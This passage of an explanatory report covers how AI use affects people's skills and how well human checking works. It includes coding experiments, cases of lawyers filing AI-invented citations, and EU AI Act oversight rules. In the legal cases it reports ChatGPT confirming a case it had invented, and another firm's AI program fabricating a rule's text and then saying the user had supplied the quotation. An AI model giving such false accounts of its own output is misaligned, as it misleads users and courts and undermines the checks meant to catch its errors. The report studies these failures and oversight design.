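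Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. All had instructions and could search the web. Half could also use an AI assistant that would write the complete solution if asked. All participants then took a quiz without AI on finding errors in code, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

Those who had used AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, compared with about 65% for the others. Anthropic, the AI company that did the research, reports 67% for the group without AI in its summary, but the paper's gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz implies about 65%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished.

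The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a checker needs most. Participants without AI ran into a median of three errors while coding, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think solving these errors taught the group without AI how the library works.

Anthropic sells AI coding tools, although the assistant in this experiment ran on GPT-4o, a model from its competitor OpenAI. The company had no obvious commercial reason to want this result, which makes the finding easier to believe. Anthropic's suggestion that "learning modes" in AI products can help deserves more caution, because the company offers such modes itself and the experiment did not test them. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it did not measure what people would remember months later.

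### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
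| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly better than the group without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. The overall loss therefore came from about half of the AI users. The rest seem to have learned as much as people who worked without AI.

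This does not prove that asking questions preserves learning. People chose how to use the AI, and those who were more curious or already understood more may have asked better questions. The groups were also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. The recordings do suggest that retyping the AI's code does not help, since people who retyped it scored about the same as those who pasted it.

### Agents, students and consultants

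*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programmers understand their own code when an AI agent has written it. Fifty-four computer science students built a website with a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

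The students with the agent finished faster and produced more accurate websites, but did much worse on questions about how their own code worked. They knew they understood it less well but still preferred the agent. Among students who used it, beginners submitted websites as accurate as those of more skilled students but understood them less, so a manager who saw only the finished work could not have told who was able to check it.

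All the students then had to add features using only the limited chatbot. Those who had used the agent did about as well as the others because they started from better code. When the researchers accounted for that advantage, the agent users did worse.

Studies of other kinds of work have found similar results. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which nearly 1,000 students practiced with or without GPT-4. Unrestricted access raised students' practice scores by 48%, but their exam scores were 17% lower when access was removed. Shen and Tamkin cite research in which AI improved people's workplace writing but left no benefit when they next wrote alone. They also cite a study that likened AI to an "exoskeleton" because consultants who used it for data science lost their new abilities without it.

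AI does not always have this effect. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) summarizes a 2023 randomized trial with learners aged 10 to 17, in which an AI code generator improved task completion and retention without harming their later work by hand. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), some engineers said AI helped them learn unfamiliar programming languages and concepts faster. These are the engineers' own impressions, but they fit the results of the participants who used the assistant to ask about concepts.

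AI may also affect learning by changing what people do at work. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that with AI they searched documentation less, stepped through code less to see how it ran, talked problems through with colleagues less, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They did not report finding and fixing fewer bugs, so they still got some of the practice that seemed to help the programmers who learned Trio without AI.

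### Practicing without AI

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommended scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and tracking doctors' performance separately with and without it. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommended such sessions for trainees. Neither group tested the idea.

In the Polish study, doctors still did 47% of the examinations without the software after it arrived. If AI caused the drop in detection, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Working without AI may not be enough to maintain their skill if doctors never learn what they missed. A clinic could record these examinations and run the software on the video afterwards to show doctors any growths they overlooked.

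An employer would also have to make sure that people worked unaided. In an early pilot for the Trio experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About 25% still did so in a second pilot with stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to confirm that participants followed the rule.

### Trying first and asking for explanations

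Of these studies, the website experiment comes closest to testing what happens when people attempt a task before they see an AI's version, because some students had only a limited chatbot. The researchers assigned students to the chatbot at random, so the result is good evidence that writing code with some help leads to better understanding than reviewing an agent's code. Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file understood more than those who let them through automatically, but less than the average student with the chatbot. Students with the chatbot worked more slowly and less accurately, which an employer might accept for a trainee but not for every task.

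The evidence that asking for explanations helps is weaker. Asking was associated with high scores in the Trio experiment, but in the website experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain their code had the lowest average understanding of the four ways of prompting that Balepur and colleagues compared. They may have asked because they were already lost. Their requests were also sometimes very broad, such as for an explanation of the whole project, whereas the Trio participants often asked about a specific function. Neither experiment randomly assigned people to ask for explanations, so it is still unclear whether asking improves understanding.

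### Entry-level work as training

Organizations often give AI routine tasks first, and beginners learn by doing those same tasks. Anthropic advises managers to make sure that engineers keep learning as they work, but its experiment did not test any way to do this.

The housing association could have each new repairs officer write some letters from scratch. Suppose an officer handles forty letters a day, and writing one takes 15 minutes while checking a draft takes three. Writing four of the forty would add 48 minutes to the day, and the officer would write nearly 900 letters in a 220-day working year. The association should choose harder cases for this, such as those involving heating, gas or other exceptions, because most letters picked at random would be simple. An experienced colleague could correct the officer's letter before showing them the AI's draft.

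Such a program is easy to cut because its cost is immediate, while its benefit comes years later and may go to another employer if the officer leaves. Experience alone may not solve the problem either. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional developers, concludes that people can learn to work well with AI, but that seniority does not reliably provide this skill. New officers would therefore also need practice in checking drafts, with feedback on the errors they miss.

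### Skills that people can let go

Some lost skills are not worth preserving. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practice that part less and can put their attention elsewhere. For example, a doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for growths might take more care to expose hidden parts of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to the effects of calculators and autopilots. They believe the Polish study shows it already happening, but the study did not measure where the doctors put their attention.

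An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre sums up one side of the argument as "who cares if more cancer is identified". Let B be the detection rate before AI, U the doctors' later rate without it, A their rate with it, and s the share of examinations in which it is on. Then:

Overall detection rate = s × A + (1 − s) × U

This is higher than B when s > (B − U) / (A − U)

Suppose the Polish drop of 6 points was real and the software adds 8.1 points, the average gain in a meta-analysis of 20 trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. The clinics would then find adenomas in more patients than before if they used the software in at least 74% of examinations. If the software adds only 2.9 points, the gain the Polish clinics saw, they would find adenomas in fewer patients than before even if they always used it.

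The expert counters that a biased AI could make its own mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervises it. Van de Sande and colleagues likewise consider reallocation unsafe unless people keep the abilities they need when the tool is absent, degraded or misleading. If the tool is absent, the work can sometimes wait or go to someone who still has the skill. A misleading tool is more dangerous because someone has to notice the error first. Letting people lose a skill is therefore safe only if errors are harmless or another check would reveal them. The organization also has to keep measuring how reliable the tool is on the organization's own cases.

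The repairs officer could safely forget how to lay out a letter, because a badly formatted one is easy to spot and does little harm. They could stop memorizing deadlines if a separate program looked up the right clause for each type of repair and someone regularly tested that program. But they would still need to recognize that an alarm going off twice near a broken boiler is an emergency, unless the association had another dependable way to catch such emergencies.

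## Lawyers who filed invented citations, and European rules on human oversight

Organizations often respond to the risk of AI errors by making someone answerable for the result. Courts punish lawyers who file false material, and the European Union's AI Act tries to establish responsibility before errors occur by requiring companies to put suitable people in charge of oversight. Lawyers are a good test of whether a duty to check leads to checking, because they had that duty long before AI, can lose money or their right to practice for neglecting it, and can usually look up a citation in minutes.

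### Mata v. Avianca

*Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, by the judge, Castel (2023), describes in detail the first prominent case of a lawyer citing decisions that an AI had invented. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, cited the invented decisions to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

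Schwartz had practiced for about 30 years, but in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He used ChatGPT, which he thought was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy paused the deadline. It did so without citing any cases, so he asked it to "provide case law in support" and then to "show me more cases". ChatGPT supplied case names, citations and excerpts, including those of six decisions that did not exist.

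Schwartz confirmed two of the cases in his usual research service, but he couldn't find the full text of another, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. It is unclear whether he looked before first citing the case or only before sending the court an excerpt. Either way, the failed search was evidence that the case was invented, but he testified that he "just never thought it could be made up." He assumed that ChatGPT had found it somewhere he could not, perhaps because it was unpublished.

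Schwartz was not admitted to the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases it cited. When Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases, he forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. The court then ordered copies of the decisions, and the two lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The *Varghese* excerpt starts with a claim over the death of George Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight, so reading its opening would have shown that it was fake.

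Castel ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found bad faith partly because the lawyers kept defending the cases after others had questioned them.

### Asking the chatbot to confirm a citation

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It answered that the case existed and was in two major legal databases. He first implied that this answer had reassured him, but later said he had asked only after becoming suspicious, so it is unclear whether the answer misled him.

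ChatGPT had generated a plausible citation and then a plausible answer to a question about it, without looking the decision up in a database. Because it could easily generate a "yes" about a case it had invented, its answer was worthless as evidence that the case was real.

More recent systems may indicate uncertainty or search for a source, but a user still has to act on the result. The English judgment *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026) describes how this went wrong at Pinsent Masons, a large international law firm. The firm had applied to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to a colleague, and the judge asked what power the court had to release the practitioner from liability. A junior solicitor asked the firm's AI program, and its answer cited rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules as the source of this power.

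The junior asked what the rule said "exactly". The program produced convincing text, then warned that the wording might be wrong and advised checking the government's legislation website. It repeated this advice several times on the day the letter went out. When the junior asked where the quotation had come from, the program replied that the junior had supplied it, although the program had invented it ten days earlier. At 2:42 p.m. the program gave its last warning, adding that checking would take a few minutes. The junior sent the letter nine minutes later, apparently without checking.

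After the judge objected that no such text existed, the junior pasted the real rule into the same program, which now found that the quoted words appeared nowhere in the rule. AI can therefore help check a citation if somebody gives it the authoritative text to compare with. The junior then used the program to help write a second letter, which misled the court again by explaining that the quoted words had been a "summary".

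### Two large firms with review procedures

Two of the junior's senior colleagues at Pinsent Masons had approved the first letter. The partner, who had more than 25 years' experience, took the quotation at face value and called the letter "good to go". The senior associate had once looked for such a power herself and found none, but she assumed that the junior had found something she had missed. She gave the letter only a cursory review because the partner had already checked it. Neither knew that the junior had used AI.

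The firm's policy warned that AI could fabricate material and told supervisors to check AI-assisted work "in the usual way". Supervisors can usually assume that a solicitor who quotes a rule has seen it, but the AI had made that assumption unsafe, and nobody had told the supervisors that this problem applied here. The judge caught the error because he knew this part of the rules and was surprised by a power he had never noticed. He opened the rule, then searched the others for the quoted words.

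In April 2026, the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologized for AI-invented material in an emergency bankruptcy motion. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the firm has more than 900 lawyers and told the judge that it had comprehensive AI policies and training but that staff had not followed them. A secondary review missed the false citations. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that opposing lawyers found them.

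### Four failures and the checks that catch them

| Failure | Example | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Not checking | The junior solicitor quoted a rule without opening it | Open every cited source in an official or established database |
| Checking with the same tool | Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether its case was real | Search independently, and remove anything that cannot be found |
| Checking that a case exists but not what it says | Lawyers cite real decisions for things the decisions do not say | Find the quoted words and the passage that supports the claim |
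| Signing for a colleague's work | LoDuca read the filing only for style | Ask for the supporting passages and read them before signing |

The third failure, citing a real case for something it does not say, is the hardest to catch quickly. In *Mata*, almost none of the real decisions in the filing supported the points the lawyers cited them for. Stephenson Harwood's *Law and error* describes a later English case, *Al-Haroun*, in which some authorities were fictitious and others did not contain the passages quoted from them. Software that only checks whether a case exists would accept the real cases despite these errors.

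*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which lawyers admitted using AI without verifying its citations and filed a corrected brief the next day. They had removed the invented quotation marks without checking the claims against the decisions, so the new brief still described the cases inaccurately.

Anyone who signs someone else's work needs to see the evidence as well as the finished document. The author could attach each source, mark the relevant passage and say whether AI helped find the source. The signer could then check the passages without repeating all the research. This would have made the invented rule easy to catch, because the junior would have had to find a genuine copy to attach.

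In England, Sharp (2025) says in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, a leading judgment on AI in legal work, that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even when they rely on research by others. This duty covers a lawyer who signs a filing that someone else researched. Courts do not always punish the signer as heavily as the other lawyers involved. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware federal judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules but fined only two of them $3,000. The third had received the filing at the last minute but accepted responsibility.

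None of the four checks finds an important precedent that the AI left out. A lawyer has to search separately for contrary decisions. Opposing lawyers often do this, but the Pinsent Masons application had no opponent, so the court depended more than usual on the firm's care.

### Whether sanctions have reduced the number of cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 decisions worldwide, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal-data company. In June 2025 the total was 149, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025).

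| Year | US decisions involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

That is an increase from about 17 a month in 2025 to about 39 a month in 2026. In Britain, a barrister's separate tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Sanctions have not stopped the problem, but these figures can't show whether they have slowed it. More lawyers now use AI, and judges and opponents may be more alert to false citations, so the count could rise even if sanctions deter some lawyers. The database counts decisions, including warnings, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings had no errors or had errors that went unnoticed. Professional penalties also don't apply to people who represent themselves, who account for 885 of the US decisions.

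The penalties vary widely. Vaquill AI found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 US decisions involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. The largest, which may include legal fees as well as fines, was about $110,000 in an Oregon case. In June 2026, a federal appeals court ordered lawyers to pay $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case as a sanction and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to those who had uncovered the false citations.

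A simple calculation shows why a typical fine may not be enough. Let p be the probability that a filing contains an invented citation, q the probability that someone notices it, L the resulting loss to the lawyer and C the cost of checking. A lawyer who thinks only about money will check when:

p × q × L > C

Suppose that checking takes an hour worth $300, that 5% of unchecked filings contain an invented citation and that half of those filings are caught. Checking is then worth the money only if being caught costs more than $12,000, four times the median figure. A suspension or a lost client could easily cost more than that, so the full penalty may justify checking even when the fine alone does not.

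But the calculation has no effect on a lawyer who thinks p is zero. Schwartz did not believe ChatGPT could invent cases, and the senior associate at Pinsent Masons said she was still unaware in early 2026 that AI did this. In the cockpit experiments, making pilots accountable likewise had no significant effect on their performance.

How severely courts punish lawyers also depends largely on what the lawyers do after someone finds the error. Two US appeals courts said in 2026 that they would or might have imposed lighter sanctions if the lawyers had been more open. This gives lawyers a strong reason to admit a mistake but a weaker reason to look for one before filing.

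### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The main oversight rules in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medical devices. The high-risk category also covers AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not ordinary research tools used by lawyers. It probably doesn't cover a program that drafts letters about boiler repairs either.

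Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The system must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
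- intervene or stop the system safely

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. This would rule out giving the job to someone who cannot overrule the machine. It would not necessarily have prevented the Pinsent Masons letter, even if the Act had applied, because the partner was experienced and had full authority to stop the letter but did not open the rule.

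Naming automation bias in law does not tell companies how to reduce it. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), point out that the Act asks developers to enable users to be aware of the bias, although its causes include the setting in which people use the system. If a hospital gives a doctor too many drafts to read, the doctor can miss errors even on a well-designed screen. Awareness is also a weak remedy, as Skitka's experiment with students showed. In a later experiment with students, training on the errors that automation bias causes worked better, but it reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

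### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Article 4 of the Act originally contained a separate duty on AI literacy. From February 2025, it required companies that develop or use AI to do their best to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. The duty covered AI systems generally, so it was relevant to law firms and housing associations as well as to users of high-risk systems.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, weakened that duty, and companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The European Commission had proposed going further and giving governments and the Commission the job of encouraging training. The practical loss is hard to judge because the trials of AI-literacy courses for doctors did not show whether the courses protected anyone from wrong advice. But the senior associate could at least have learned from a basic course that AI invents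 quotations.

The Omnibus also postponed the rules on high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. It will therefore be several years before anyone can measure whether Articles 14 and 26 lead to better checking.

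### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, doubts that such rules can work as intended. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the rules can make matters worse. A government may adopt a flawed system it would otherwise have rejected, because the promise of human review makes the system seem safe. If the system then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the decision.

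Court sanctions offer some support for the point about blame. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) reports that the court punished the lawyer who had failed to verify a brief but chose not to penalize his firm. Even so, whether oversight shifts blame unfairly depends largely on whether the reviewer had a realistic chance of finding the error. It seems fair to hold a lawyer responsible for a citation that takes minutes to look up, but it would be less fair to blame a doctor if the hospital had allowed thirty seconds to compare a draft with hundreds of pages of records.

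Green would no longer let agencies presume that human review works. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that people could oversee it in the proposed way. The public could then review that case before the agency adopted the system.

### Replies to Green

The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Others include giving reasons for a decision and treating the person affected with dignity. A tenant may reasonably want to speak to a human officer even if that officer rarely improves the letters. That is a good reason to keep the officer, but it doesn't justify telling tenants that the officer makes the letters safe. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify what the person is there to do and to design the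 rules around that role.

Another reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions. Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that an overseer needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions and suitable intentions. Meeting these conditions takes more than putting someone's name on an approval form. But the supervisors at Pinsent Masons seem to have had the power, access and good intentions, so an organization also needs to find out what its reviewers actually do.

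Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker propose using signal detection theory to study how well overseers detect wrong or unfair output. The same theory explains baggage screeners' misses in terms of thresholds. An organization could apply this idea by testing its reviewers on seeded errors, under normal time pressure, before relying on their checks. It should set the required catch rate before the test so that it isn't tempted to accept whatever result it gets.

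Such a test is affordable but imprecise. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 80%, but that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. They will probably also do worse in daily work than in the test because of the prevalence effect. The organization would therefore need to keep planting errors after the system goes into use, and repeat the full test whenever the AI or the reviewers' workload changes substantially.

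Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A regulator could still ask for test results as evidence that oversight is effective, and an organization would find it harder to meet that request with a policy document or a training certificate. If the reviewers failed the test, the organization would have to change how they work or reconsider using the system, instead of waiting for an error and disciplining whoever had signed off on the work.
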